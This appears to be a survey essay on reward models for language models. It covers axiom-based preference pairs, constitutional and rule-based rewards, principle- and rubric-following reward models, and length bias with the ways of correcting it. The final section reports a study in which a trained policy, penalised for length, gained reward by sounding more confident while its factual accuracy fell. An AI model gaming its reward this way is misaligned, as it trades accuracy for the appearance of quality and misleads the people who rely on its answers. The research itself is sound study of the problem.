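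The fifth row is a reason to be cautious about the annotators' judgments. In 39% of cases, they preferred an answer with deliberately false claims to the one that Stack Exchange readers had liked best. GPT-4 did so in about 13% of cases when given the same task for comparison.

### The loss and the model

The preference model takes a question, one answer and, optionally, evidence passages as input, and returns a number. Most experiments used a T5 language model with 220 million parameters. Rosset and colleagues trained every variant for 16,000 steps, so variants with more axioms didn't get more training. They used the margin loss again, but with a separate margin for each pair of human answers, equal to the base-10 logarithm of the ratio of their upvotes. An answer with 15 upvotes has to score at least log₁₀(15/4) ≈ 0.57 higher than one with 4. Machine-written answers have no upvotes, so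 their margin is fixed at 0.25.

### Agreement with human judges

The main test used 500 difficult questions with no single right answer, such as "what really keeps women out of tech". GPT-4, ChatGPT and Vicuna, a smaller open model, wrote the answers, some with the help of web searches. At least three annotators judged each pair of answers. The test measured how often the model gave the higher score to the answer that most annotators preferred, which would happen 50% of the time by guessing.

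| Training data | Agreement with people |
|---|---|
| Upvotes only (axiom 0) | 38.3% |
| Axioms 0 and 1 | 34.2% |
| Axioms 0 to 2 | 56.5% |
| Axioms 0 to 4 | 65.9% |
| Axioms 0 to 5 | 66.8% |
| GPT-4, for comparison | 65.4% |

The first two results are well below chance, so these models usually preferred the wrong answer. The model trained on upvotes tended to rank answers from text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model, first and those from GPT-4 near the bottom. Reversing every score of the model trained on axioms 0 and 1 would give 65.8% agreement, almost as much as the full set of axioms achieved. The answers in most test pairs must therefore differ in some broad property that people liked and this model penalised. That property could be thoroughness or length, and the paper gives no length baseline for this test.

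The jump to 56.5% came with axiom 2, which also added the first machine-written answers to the training data. Every answer in the test is machine-written, so familiarity with that kind of writing could explain much of the improvement. The experiment has no control for this, such as a variant trained on ChatGPT answers without search results.

Rosset and colleagues emphasise that their small model matched human preferences more often than GPT-4 did, by 1.4 percentage points. Most of the published percentages are multiples of 0.4, which suggests about 250 pairs for each of the nine comparisons, or some 2,250 in total. With that many pairs, a 1.4-point lead could easily arise by chance. GPT-4 also rated 8.9% of cases as ties. If the paper counts these as disagreements, giving half credit for them would raise GPT-4's agreement rate to about 70%. The small model's closeness to GPT-4 is still notable,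 since it costs far less to run. GPT-4 also had the advantage of being given all the answers to a question at once, while the preference model scored each one separately.

### One axiom undoing another

A second set of tests used held-out pairs made by the axioms' procedures. In one test, the preference model had to score the answer ChatGPT wrote with search results above the one it wrote without them. Rosset and colleagues ran this test both with and without giving the preference model the search results.

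| Training data | Correct without evidence | Correct with evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Axiom 0 | 70.0% | 64.0% |
| Axioms 0 and 1 | 77.7% | 53.9% |
| Axioms 0 to 2 | 76.4% | 69.5% |
| Axioms 0 to 3 | 71.3% | 22.8% |
| Axioms 0 to 4 | 55.1% | 73.7% |
| Axioms 0 to 5 | 53.4% | 79.0% |

Adding the truthfulness axiom cut accuracy with evidence from 69.5% to 22.8%, so the model usually preferred the answer that ignored the evidence. The paper doesn't explain the drop, but a likely reason is that the corrupted answers in axiom 3 started as answers based on search results. They still cite the passages and share much of their wording, so the model may have learned that an answer resembling the evidence is probably corrupted. Axiom 4 has the opposite effect because it rewards answers that use relevant passages, and adding it brought accuracy back up to 73.7%.

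Accuracy without evidence fell from 71.3% to 55.1% when axiom 4 was added and did not recover, ending at 53.4%, close to chance. A 7-billion-parameter version trained on all six axioms reached 74.3% without evidence and 72.1% with it, so part of the conflict may come from the small model's limited capacity. The interference came from the examples chosen to represent the principles, not the principles themselves, since an answer can be both truthful and well supported.

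Accuracy on these tests measures how well a model follows the procedures, which isn't always what people want. Annotators preferred the answer with search results only 57.4% of the time, although they judged Stack Exchange questions and the test used MS MARCO questions. On axiom 5, the fully trained small model scored the combined answer above the top human answer in 97.4% of cases, while annotators preferred it in 80.3%. When Rosset and colleagues replaced the fixed margins in the larger version with margins based on GPT-4's scores, that model's rate fell from 99.0% to 59.0%, well below the human rate. The margin thus affected the strength of this preference as much as the choice of axiom did.

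### What the ranking tests measured

The paper's largest gains are in ranking answers on Stack Exchange, where the task is to place the answer with the most upvotes as high as possible. The relevance axiom more than doubled MRR, from 31.2 to 64.3, and the other four axioms together added another 0.3. GPT-4 scored 45.5, and two open reward models with about 7 billion parameters scored 25.0 and 26.8.

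These lists contain an average of 3.6 answers to the question and 40 answers to related questions, chosen in the same way as the rejected answers in axiom 1. The test therefore rewards the skill that axiom 1 trains. A program that removed every off-topic answer and put the rest in random order would score about 56. The preference model scores higher, so it has learned something about quality, but most of its improvement comes from recognising answers to a different question. The same applies to the tests on Reddit forums, which use the same kind of off-topic answers, though the model's lead over such a program is larger on the history forum (63 against about 44). A language model in training seldom answers the wrong question, so this skill would be of little use in a reward model.

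A similar overlap affects the results on MS MARCO, where the model ranks passages instead of answers, because the training data for axiom 4 included pairs of MS MARCO passages. BM25 scored 18.4. The preference model scored 16.1 with axioms 0 and 1, fell to 9.7 with axiom 2, and passed BM25 only with axiom 4, at 25.0.

The WebGPT comparisons are a better guide to performance on unfamiliar data because Rosset and colleagues didn't train on them. They consist of 17,622 pairs of answers written by one web-browsing language model, with a clear human preference in each pair.

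| Model | Correct on WebGPT pairs |
|---|---|
| Prefer the longer answer | 56.7% |
| Upvotes only, 220 million parameters | 51.1% |
| Axioms 0 to 5, 220 million parameters | 58.1% |
| Axioms 0 to 5, 7 billion parameters | 59.9% |
| OpenAssistant reward model, 6.7 billion parameters | 76.5% |

The comparison with OpenAssistant is unfair in one respect, because OpenAssistant's training data included WebGPT. But the preference model beat the rule of picking the longer answer by only 1.4 points. Both answers in a WebGPT pair address the question and cite sources, so they differ less than a sound answer and a deliberately damaged one. The same difficulty arises when a reward model is in use, because it compares answers that a single policy wrote to the same prompt.

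Rosset and colleagues used the preference model to guide a research assistant built on Vicuna, but they never trained a policy on the model's scores, which they describe as outside the scope of the study. The model ranked search queries and passages, and helped Vicuna revise its answer in small steps that raised the score. People preferred the guided answers to plain Vicuna's in 59.5% of pairs. But at least one annotator marked irrelevant material in 39.1% of the guided answers, compared with 16.8% of the plain ones, and inaccuracies in 10.4%, compared with 7.6%. The assistant could also search the web, so the comparison doesn't show how much the preference model contributed to the improvement or the flaws. Six of the nine comparisons in the main test include answers from this assistant or corrected versions of them, so the preference model was partly scoring text it had helped to select.

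### How these axioms differ from those of 2004

A retrieval axiom describes two documents, so anyone can check whether TFC1 applies by counting the words in them. The 2023 axioms instead describe how two answers were produced. A reader who doesn't know where two answers came from can't tell whether axiom 2 applies. The axiom can therefore label new pairs produced in the same way, but it can't rank two existing answers of unknown origin. The 2019 edits fall in between because a program makes them but a formal rule determines their order.

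The standard of proof is also different. Fang and colleagues gave up their first version of TDC over a single counterexample, the query "SVM tutorial". Under the 70% threshold, a type of pair could stay in the training data even with exceptions in three cases out of ten. That is sensible for a rule about truthfulness or thoroughness, which word counts can't define, but it makes the 2023 rules closer to noisy labels than to axioms. The repaired BM25 can be proved algebraically to satisfy TFC1 for every pair of documents the constraint covers, while the only evidence for the preference model is its success rate on held-out examples.

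Researchers also use "axiom" in a third sense for reward models, borrowed from the theory of voting. *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* (2024) adapts rules such as unanimity, under which a model should score one answer above another if every annotator prefers it. Other voting rules have no clear counterpart because a reward model doesn't have to choose a single winner. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) examines how much a simple reward model must adjust its scores for individual answers to satisfy such rules. These axioms are as formal as those of 2004, but they concern how to combine different people's opinions rather than what makes an answer good.

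### Made-to-order pairs since 2023

Rosset and colleagues wrote in their preprint that they had released the model, but in the abstract of the published version they wrote that they intend to release it. In April 2024, the model's page on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, *axiomatic_preference_model*, had an empty description and no downloads in the previous month. In a 2023 post on that page, *let's see it!*, a user called odellus asked when the model would be released, and nobody had replied by November 2024. Without the model, other researchers can't easily check the results or train a policy against it.

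Later methods also produce pairs whose order is known in advance. *Just Say What You Want* (2024) instructs a language model to write one answer that deserves 10 out of 10 and one that deserves less, and labels them accordingly. This needs no judge, but it relies on the model to write a worse answer when told to. The more common practice, as *Boosting Reward Model with Preference-Conditional Multi-Aspect Synthetic Data Generation* (2024) describes it, is to have a strong language model choose between two answers, although its choice may differ from a person's. *Limited Preference Data?* (2025) generates pairs as numerical representations inside a language model rather than as text, because human preferences are slow and costly to collect.

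All of these pairs still train a model that returns a single number. Rosset and colleagues list this among the limitations of their model, since a low score doesn't tell a developer which principle an answer broke or how to improve it. In *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering*, Xu, Song and colleagues (2023) similarly urged researchers to give up the single overall score for long answers and assess qualities such as factuality and completeness separately.

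## Reward models that follow written principles, 2022 to 2026

Rosset and colleagues trained their preference model on pairs chosen to represent principles such as truthfulness, but did not give the model the principles as input. To change the principles' relative importance, a developer would have to make new pairs and retrain the model. Other systems give the written principles to a language model when it labels training pairs or each time it scores an answer. Principles supplied at scoring are easy to change, but the score then depends more on how the language model interprets their wording.

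### Labelling pairs by a constitution

*Constitutional AI* (2022), from Anthropic, describes how to train a relatively harmless assistant without human labels for harm. Developers write a short list of principles, called a constitution. The assistant writes two answers to a prompt. A language model then reads the prompt, both answers and a principle such as "choose the response that is less harmful", and picks one answer. A preference model learns from these choices and from human judgments of helpfulness, and training then proceeds as usual.

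One aim of using written principles was to avoid collecting new human labels whenever the objective changes, but developers must still relabel the response pairs by machine and retrain the preference model. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) also object in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* that general principles leave the labelling model a lot of discretion over what counts as harmful.

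### Adding up graded statements

The rules for DeepMind's chatbot Sparrow (2022) were more specific. A separate reward model took a rule and a conversation as input and estimated whether the chatbot had broken the rule. According to Mu and colleagues, people had to annotate more than 14,000 conversations for this.

At OpenAI, Mu and colleagues used a language model as the grader instead. They split a safety policy into yes-or-no statements about an answer, such as "contains a short apology" or "contains judgmental language". The grader estimates the probability φ that each statement is true, and a weighted sum of these probabilities is added to the score of a reward model trained only for helpfulness:

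$$R(x,y)=R_{\text{help}}(x,y)+\sum_i w_i\,\phi_i(x,y)$$

Suppose "refuses" has a weight of 2 and "judgmental" has a weight of −1.5. A polite refusal with probabilities of 0.95 and 0.10 for these features gains 1.75 points, while a scolding one with 0.95 and 0.90 gains 0.55. To fit the weights, the researchers had a language model write answers that the policy ranks. When the assistant should refuse a request, a good refusal ranks above a scolding one, which ranks above an answer that complies. Like the 2023 axioms, this method produces ranked pairs, but they are used to fit only about 20 weights instead of a whole network.

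The assistant trained with rules scored 97.1 on a measure that combines safety with not refusing harmless requests. An assistant trained only to be helpful scored 95.8, and one trained on human safety labels scored 91.7. Much of the rules' advantage over human labels came from fewer needless refusals.

The method depends on the grader's accuracy. On 518 hand-labelled answers, graders of four sizes were correct 44%, 68%, 75% and 94% of the time. The researchers had adjusted the grader's instructions using those same answers, so accuracy on new ones may be lower.

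### Reading the principle while scoring

SALMON (2023) introduced what its developers called an instructable reward model, which takes written instructions as an additional input. They released an assistant trained with it but not the reward model itself, so other researchers couldn't easily test how it handled unfamiliar principles.

*RewardAnything* (Yu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) presents a reward model that reads a principle, a prompt and a list of answers, writes out its reasoning, and then scores and ranks the answers. The researchers wrote 200 principles about content, structure, tone, logic and style, and used 150 for training and 50 for testing. Four large language models ranked the answers under each principle, and a program took the longest order that most of them supported as the correct ranking.

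RewardAnything is itself trained by reinforcement learning, with an algorithm called GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization). For each list, the model writes G different evaluations o₁ to o_G, and training maximises

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac1G\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac1{|o_i|}\sum_{t=1}^{|o_i|}\min\big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_{i,t},1-\epsilon,1+\epsilon)\,A_i\big)\right]-\beta D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

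Here A_i is positive if evaluation i's reward is above the group's average and negative if it is below. The ratio ρ is the probability of token t under the current model divided by its probability under the version that generated it. Training makes the tokens of better evaluations more probable. The clip limits how much one update can gain from doing so, and the last term penalises moving far from a reference model. Each evaluation's reward is 0.15 times a format score plus 0.85 times an accuracy score. The accuracy score penalises some mistakes more than others. If the correct scores are 5, 2 and 1, swapping the top two answers lowers the accuracy score more than swapping the bottom two.

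The test, RABench, combines the 50 unused principles with prompts from an existing benchmark and answers from ten language models. Two people checked each ranking, and Yu and colleagues kept the 1,002 that both accepted, which are equivalent to 31,806 pairs.

| Model | Pairs in the correct order |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 82.5% |
| RewardAnything (8 billion parameters) | 81.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 80.7% |
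| FsfairX, a conventional reward model | 71.4% |
| Qwen3-8B, the model RewardAnything started from | 71.3% |
| RewardAnything trained and tested without principles | 67.4% |

GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3 were two of the four models used to set the correct rankings, and RewardAnything was trained on rankings by the same four. The scores therefore partly measure agreement with those models. The bottom row shows that a model can order two-thirds of the pairs correctly without being given the principle, presumably because some answers are better by almost any standard. Including the principle adds about 14 points.

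The wording of a principle also matters. On pairs that matched a plain correct answer with an elaborate wrong one, RewardAnything reached 82.5% accuracy when instructed to consider only correctness. The principle "Good responses should be accurate and detailed" could do worse than the nearly empty "Good responses are preferred", because it lists two qualities without ranking them.

### The same two answers under two principles

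*RLBFF* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses a simpler scoring method. Its reward model takes a prompt, one answer and a principle, and predicts whether the answer satisfies the principle. The score is log P(yes) − log P(no). The 1,414 different principles came from comments that people had written about answers, and many are single words such as "clarity".

Suppose someone asks why steel bridges rust faster near the sea. Answer A says that salt makes the moisture on the steel conduct electricity better, which speeds up rusting. Answer B says the same, then explains the role of oxygen, how salt gets under damaged paint and how often engineers should wash the steel. With made-up probabilities, the scores might be as follows.

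| Principle | P(yes) for A | Score of A | P(yes) for B | Score of B | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Be concise | 0.90 | 2.20 | 0.30 | −0.85 | A |
| Be thorough | 0.20 | −1.39 | 0.85 | 1.73 | B |

A conventional reward model gives each answer one score, so the same answer must rank higher in both cases. If a developer wants both qualities and takes a weighted average of the probabilities, A beats B only when conciseness has more than 52% of the weight.

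### Criteria for a single prompt

DeepSeek-GRM (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, generates its own criteria for a prompt before it grades the answers, because a principle like "Be thorough" is too general to determine what an answer about rust, for example, should contain. Wang and colleagues point out that users can't replace these criteria with their own.

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, prepare the criteria before training. For about 40,000 medical and scientific questions, a language model read a reference answer and wrote a rubric, usually of seven or eight items. A judging model then checks each item, and the reward is the weighted share of items that the answer satisfies:

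$$r(x,y)=\frac{\sum_j w_j\,c_j(x,y)}{\sum_j w_j}$$

Here c is 1 if the answer satisfies the item and 0 if it doesn't. Essential items have a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7, optional ones 0.3 and pitfalls to avoid 0.9.

One rubric concerns how much sodium bicarbonate a patient with severe acidosis should get in the first four hours. The standard dosing formula gives 780 units, but the reference answer recommends only about 150 at first because rapid correction is dangerous. The rubric's seven items have a total weight of 5.3. An answer that applies the dosing formula, uses the patient's data and explains the diagnosis, but recommends the full 780 units, can earn 1.0 + 0.7 + 0.3 = 2.0, a reward of 0.38. An answer that gives only the right dose may earn 1.0, a reward of 0.19. The rubric marks the safe dose as essential, but the scoring formula lets points from other items make up for missing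 it.

In another version, the judge reads the whole rubric and gives one mark from 1 to 10. This did better overall than the weighted sum. Gunjal and colleagues used it to train a 7-billion-parameter policy with GRPO, generating 16 answers per prompt in their main set-up. In one experiment, they trained on 3,500 prompts from HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by doctors, and tested on 1,000 others.

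| What the judge used during training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Only the prompt and answer | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A machine-written rubric, made without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| A machine-written rubric, made from a reference answer | 35.9% |
| A rubric by doctors | 34.8% |

A rubric helped about as much as a reference answer, and combining them helped more. The relative gain over a judge without a rubric was up to 31% on HealthBench, but HealthBench also grades by rubric, which favours policies trained with rubrics. On a multiple-choice science test, which doesn't have this problem, the gain was up to 7%.

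The relative weights of the items hardly mattered. In a separate comparison, removing labels such as "essential" raised the HealthBench score from 37.2% to 38.8%. Weights also mattered little in *From Relevance to Utility* (2026), which applies rubrics to sets of web search results. Its reward model matched human judgments on 79.3% of 2,000 pairs with a rubric, compared with 68.7% without one. Making all weights equal lowered agreement by only 0.3 points, whereas removing the negative criteria lowered it by 6.5.

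*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) describes a related method. Small language models first write answers of varying quality to an instruction. A larger model then lists the ways an answer could fail, turns them into yes-or-no requirements and gives each an importance from 0 to 100. A judge scores two new answers on every requirement, and the policy learns to prefer the answer with the higher weighted average. For requirements such as "contains the letter R at least three times", a program also checks the answer.

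### How a principle differs from an axiom

"Be concise" resembles LNC1, under which adding a word that isn't in the query must not raise a document's score. LNC1 applies only when two documents are identical apart from the extra word, and anyone who compares the word lists will agree on which document must not score higher. A principle-following model ranks every pair, including answers A and B above, but people may disagree about whether the advice on washing is padding. Principles cover far more cases than axioms, but in most of those cases their wording doesn't determine the ranking.

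Nor does a principle hold everything else equal. The axioms state what must stay the same, such as length in TFC1, while two answers usually differ in many ways at once. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) analyses how this affects a judge who gives one overall verdict. If answer i leads answer j by Δ on the criterion of interest, the probability that the judge prefers i is

$$P(i\succ j)=\sigma\big(\beta(\alpha\Delta+Z)\big)$$

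where α is the criterion's share of the judgment, Z is the combined effect of all the other criteria and β measures how sharply the judge discriminates. With α = 0.25, a lead of 1 contributes 0.25. If the other criteria contribute −0.5, the judge will probably prefer j, and the label doesn't reveal that i was better on the criterion of interest. Asking about one criterion at a time removes Z, provided that the judge can ignore everything else. Human graders often can't, because their overall impression affects the marks they give on individual criteria.

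Violations are also harder to rule out. The repaired BM25 provably satisfies LNC1, but researchers can only test on examples whether a model follows "be concise", as they do with neural rankers. Requirements that a program can check are an exception, because the program can establish whether a response violates them, but even then the checklist method averages the program's result with the judge's score.

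### Where accuracy stands

Wang and colleagues built PrincipleBench from 487 pairs of answers in which three human annotators agreed that one answer had a stated quality, such as accuracy or freedom from repetition, and the other lacked it.

| Reward model | PrincipleBench |
|---|---|
| Reads the principle and predicts yes or no | 91.6% |
| Conventional, trained on similar data, never sees the principle | 89.5% |
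| Reads the principle and reasons before answering | 83.8% |
| RewardAnything | 73.5% |

The best model beat the conventional one by about ten pairs. An answer without errors or repetition is usually better overall, so a model can do well here without following the principle. A stricter test would include pairs whose ranking reverses when the principle changes, as in the bridge example. RewardAnything's score is also hard to compare with the others because the model is given both answers together and had to choose correctly whichever answer came first.

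Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) selected 1,147 harder pairs of answers for *RubricBench*. In many of them, the worse answer is longer, better formatted or more confident. Annotators wrote a rubric for each prompt without seeing the answers. Each judging model then compared the answers without a rubric, using a rubric it had written, and using the annotators' rubric.

| Judge | No rubric | Its own rubric | Human rubric |
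|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |

These models are much better at applying good criteria than at writing them. One prompt asked for Java code that converts every possible SQL query into another format, which isn't feasible. The human-written rubric required the answer to acknowledge this. The machine-written one required particular software libraries, so it favoured an answer that falsely claimed to handle all cases. Judges also misapplied correct rubrics. In one case, neither answer met an essential requirement, and the judge chose the one that satisfied more items overall.

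Sun, Li and colleagues achieved the strongest result of 2026 on this benchmark in *Support Vector Rubrics* (2026). They showed a model pairs of answers from a preference data set and asked which criterion would separate the better answer from the worse one, instead of asking it to describe a good answer. They added the criteria to a shared bank. For each new prompt, a small network selects up to six of them, and the judge compares the two answers on each. A weighted sum of these verdicts ranks the answers, with weights learned by minimising the Bradley–Terry loss. This is in effect a conventional preference model whose inputs are verdicts on written criteria.

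With the same judge, this method reached 82.8%, compared with 59.0% for self-written rubrics and 83.1% for human ones. GPT-5.4 reached 61.1% without a rubric. The method learned from HelpSteer3, one of the sources of RubricBench. Sun and colleagues removed training examples that shared long word sequences with the test, but the criteria may still suit HelpSteer3 better than unfamiliar data. On safety, the criteria reached 83.8%, well below the 92.5% for human rubrics.

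Rubrics written from the prompt alone still give lower accuracy than human rubrics or criteria learned from human preferences. *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (October 2026) reports 52.3% on RubricBench's chat prompts and 62.1% on its instruction-following prompts. The best accuracy on hard pairs is about 83% to 85%, and it requires one of the other two approaches.

### Principles compared with preference data

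The best evidence that stated principles help comes from Wang and colleagues, who trained a principle-reading model and a conventional one on the same prompts and answers. On RM-Bench, a test of reward models, the principle-reading model scored 83.6% and the conventional one 78.5%. The advantage was concentrated in the hard pairs, where the wrong answer looks more impressive and the principle-reading model scored 80.5% against 64.2%. On easy pairs, the conventional model led 89.2% to 85.5%. RewardAnything's published RM-Bench score of 86.4% came from an averaging error, and the corrected score is 83.1%.

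Part of the gain came because the researchers told the model what to look for, choosing a suitable principle for each category of test. When they used "accuracy of information" for every category, the score fell to 81.9%. On JudgeBench, another test, it fell from 76.3% to 70.9%, only two points above the conventional model.

They also trained a policy with each kind of reward model. On Arena Hard, which compares a policy's answers with those of a fixed reference model, the score rose from 44.0 to 55.6 with the principle-reading reward model and to 47.5 with the conventional one. But the principle-reading model in this experiment also reasoned before scoring and the conventional one didn't, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the principles.

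The checklist method has mixed results. This table shows how well a 7-billion-parameter policy followed instructions after training on different kinds of feedback.

| Feedback | IFEval | InFoBench |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 77.3 | 78.1 |
| Judge without a checklist | 75.2 | 76.1 |
| ArmoRM, a reward model | 76.0 | 83.5 |
| The same judge with a checklist | 78.6 | 84.1 |

Both tests break an instruction into separate requirements, as a checklist does. AlpacaEval compares two answers on overall quality. On that benchmark, training with Skywork, another conventional reward model, beat the checklist method by a large margin.

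Other experiments found no benefit, or even harm. *Reward Design for Physical Reasoning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested a reward that also graded the physical principle, the units and the reasoning. It produced no more correct answers than a reward for accuracy and format. Late in training, over 80% of answers met the criteria for principle and units, so those criteria did little to rank the answers. *C2* (2026) reports that self-written rubrics lowered one reward model's average accuracy from 55.0% to 52.8%. Training with deliberately helpful and misleading rubrics raised it to 58.3%.

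Scoring answers with expert-written rubrics can be less accurate than choosing the better of two answers. In *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), practising lawyers assessed documents that a language model had written for 30 legal tasks at three intended levels of quality. When the lawyers compared two documents directly, they preferred the one of higher intended quality 66.9% of the time. Rubric scores put the pair in the intended order 54.2% of the time and took more than twice as long to produce. The lawyers applied the rubrics, which other legal experts had written, to one document at a time, so some of the difference may come from comparing documents rather than from working without written criteria.

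## Length, flattery and format in reward models, 2023 to 2026

Reward models most resemble ranking functions in how they respond to length. A long document matches more query words by chance, and a long answer has more room for the details that annotators like. In both cases, the score can rise with length for good or bad reasons. Retrieval researchers had measured this effect and built corrections for it by the mid-1990s. Language model developers also noticed that answers grew longer during training, but until 2023 they mostly dismissed this as a side effect of the training algorithm.

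### How much of the gain was length

*A Long Way to Go* (Prasann Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023; not the Singhal of pivoted normalisation) measured how much of the rise in reward during training came from longer answers. It grouped a policy's answers from before and after training into bands of 20 tokens, then compared the average rise in reward within the bands with the overall rise. The two would be similar if training had improved answers of every length. On WebGPT questions, where the average answer grew from 100 to 230 tokens, the rise within bands was only 2% of the total. It was 27% on a set of conversations and 53% on Stack Exchange questions, where answers started near the length limit and had little room to grow.

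Singhal and colleagues then replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded answers only for being close to a target length. Language models acting as judges preferred the resulting policy to the untrained one about as often as they preferred the normally trained policy: 56% against 58% on WebGPT, 59% against 58% on Stack Exchange and 64% against 63% on the conversations. The judges may favour length themselves, but this can't fully explain the result, because picking the longest of eight untrained answers on WebGPT gave longer texts than the length formula did, yet won only 48% of the time. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the penalty for moving away from the reference model prevented repetitive padding, so the policy had to become more descriptive to produce longer answers.

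The reward models were the main source of the length bias. On WebGPT, the correlation between reward and length was 0.72. Balancing the training pairs by length brought the correlation to −0.13, but accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, close to guessing. The model had apparently learned little about quality beyond length.

### Correcting for length by regression

AlpacaEval, which ranks language models, uses GPT-4 Turbo to compare a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a baseline model. The baseline scores 50% against itself by definition. Its score fell to 22.9% when it was told to be concise and rose to 64.3% when it was told to give as much detail as possible.

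Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, estimate what the judge would have chosen had both answers been equally long. They fit a logistic regression to the judge's past choices:

$$P(\text{model wins})=\sigma\!\left(\theta+\phi\,\tanh\frac{\Delta\text{len}}{\text{sd}}+\psi\,\gamma_x\right)$$

Here θ is the model's general advantage over the baseline, and φ is how strongly the difference in length, Δlen, is associated with winning. The last term accounts for the difficulty of instruction x. Dividing by the standard deviation puts the length differences on a common scale, and tanh makes each further increase in the difference count for less. The method then sets the length term to zero and recomputes the win rate from the remaining fitted terms.

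Suppose θ is −0.5, φ is 1, the instruction term is zero and the model's answers are one standard deviation longer than the baseline's. The length term is then tanh(1) = 0.76, so the model wins σ(0.26) = 57% of the comparisons. At equal length it would win σ(−0.5) = 38%.

After the correction, the baseline scored 41.9% under the concise instruction and 51.6% under the detailed one. The rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a ranking based on people's votes, rose from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models, although a difference that large would arise by chance about 7% of the time. The method corrects a model's average score but doesn't supply a better score for a single answer, which training a policy requires.

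### A separate output for length

*ODIN* (2024) presents a correction inside the reward model. The network has two outputs instead of one, r_Q for quality and r_L for length, and training uses the Bradley–Terry loss on their sum, so together they must still explain people's choices. A second loss determines which output explains what:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{len}}=|\rho(r_Q,\text{len})|-\rho(r_L,\text{len})$$

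where ρ is the correlation across a batch of answers. Minimising this pushes the correlation of r_Q with length towards 0 and that of r_L towards 1. Developers then discard r_L and train the policy on r_Q alone.

The simplest alternative to the two-output model is to subtract a fixed penalty per token from an ordinary reward. To compare the two, the researchers trained many policies with different settings and plotted each one's win score against the length of its answers. The length penalty raised the best scores at a given length, and the two-output model raised them further.

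### Removing a direction from the network

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, correct a finished reward model without retraining it. They start from school maths problems. For each one, a language model writes a correct solution, averaging 171 words, and then expands it to about 477 words while keeping it correct. The reward model reads both, and the researchers record its final hidden state h, the list of numbers from which the last layer computes the score. Subtracting the average state for the short solutions from the average for the long ones gives a direction, which they scale to length 1 and call p. From then on, they remove that direction from every answer's state before the last layer scores it:

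$$h_{\text{new}}=h-(p\cdot h)\,p$$

If the last layer computes the score as w·h, this changes the score by −(p·h)(p·w). Verbose answers therefore lose points if the model rewards verbosity (p·w > 0) and gain points if it penalizes verbosity (p·w < 0).

Some current reward models favor long answers, while others penalize them. Fein and colleagues tested whether five models scored correct solutions above incorrect ones of about 184 words. An older model based on DeBERTa, a small language network, was near chance when the correct solution was short but usually chose it when it was long. Developers of several newer models, including the leader on the RewardBench 2 leaderboard, had selected training data to remove the preference for long answers, and these models sometimes ranked a wrong answer above a correct but wordy one. Removing the length direction significantly reduced both errors without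 lowering accuracy on the short solutions.

### The missing curve

Pivoted normalisation fitted the curve of retrieval against document length to the curve of relevance against length, so it kept part of the effect of length. Two corrections for reward models look especially similar. *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (2024) describes fitting a smooth curve of reward against answer length, giving most weight to answers of similar length, to estimate the bias to remove. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) trains a small network to learn the curve, alternating with training of the reward model. But both fit only the equivalent of the retrieval curve. Like the regression and the two-output model, they treat the whole relationship between reward and length as bias. If longer answers to some question are better because they contain more, these methods remove the credit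 for that too.

The counterpart of the relevance curve would plot the true quality of answers against their length. It is hard to draw because the ideal length depends on the prompt and human preferences may be biased towards length. One partial substitute is the maths test, which holds correctness fixed but works only where somebody can check correctness. Another is a 2024 analysis that, according to *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026), split an answer's chance of winning into a part independent of length and a part due to the amount of information, and concluded that long answers win mainly because they contain more information.

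*Judging the Judges* (2026) separates useful length from filler more directly, using language models as judges. In some pairs, one answer is an expanded version of the other, and in others, one is a truncated version of a complete answer. Three judges, one of them a Llama model, preferred the expanded answers, with bias scores between +0.24 and +0.44. GPT-4o was almost neutral at −0.04, and Claude leaned towards the shorter answers at −0.12. All of the judges chose the complete answer over the truncated one in 88% to 100% of cases. A length penalty would therefore reduce the Llama model's bias towards expanded answers, but would also make it choose complete answers over truncated ones less often.

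*Reliability without Validity* (2026) reports a verbosity bias below 0.011 for all 21 judges tested, including newer models such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. It uses one type of comparison and one definition of the bias, and warns against assuming that the bias is gone.

### Corrections that miss or move the bias

A length correction can remove the correlation it targets and still leave a reward model favoring longer answers during training. Fein and colleagues point out that most length corrections target a correlation pooled over many prompts, whereas policy training compares the rewards of answers to the same prompt. Suppose two answers to a simple question have 50 and 100 words and score 2 and 3, while two answers to a harder question have 150 and 200 words and score 1.5 and 2.5. The correlation between length and score over all four is zero, but the longer answer to each question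 scores higher.

Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) show in *Reward Bias Substitution* that removing one bias can strengthen another. They trained a small Llama policy with a current reward model and subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points from the reward per 100 tokens. The penalty shortened the answers, but it also made the policy express more confidence and lowered its accuracy on open-ended factual questions. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change. Without the penalty, training changed neither confidence nor accuracy. Lamparth and colleagues conclude that the policy, no longer able to gain reward through length, gained it by sounding sure. Brevity itself may explain part of the change, since short answers leave less room for hedges and for working through a problem.

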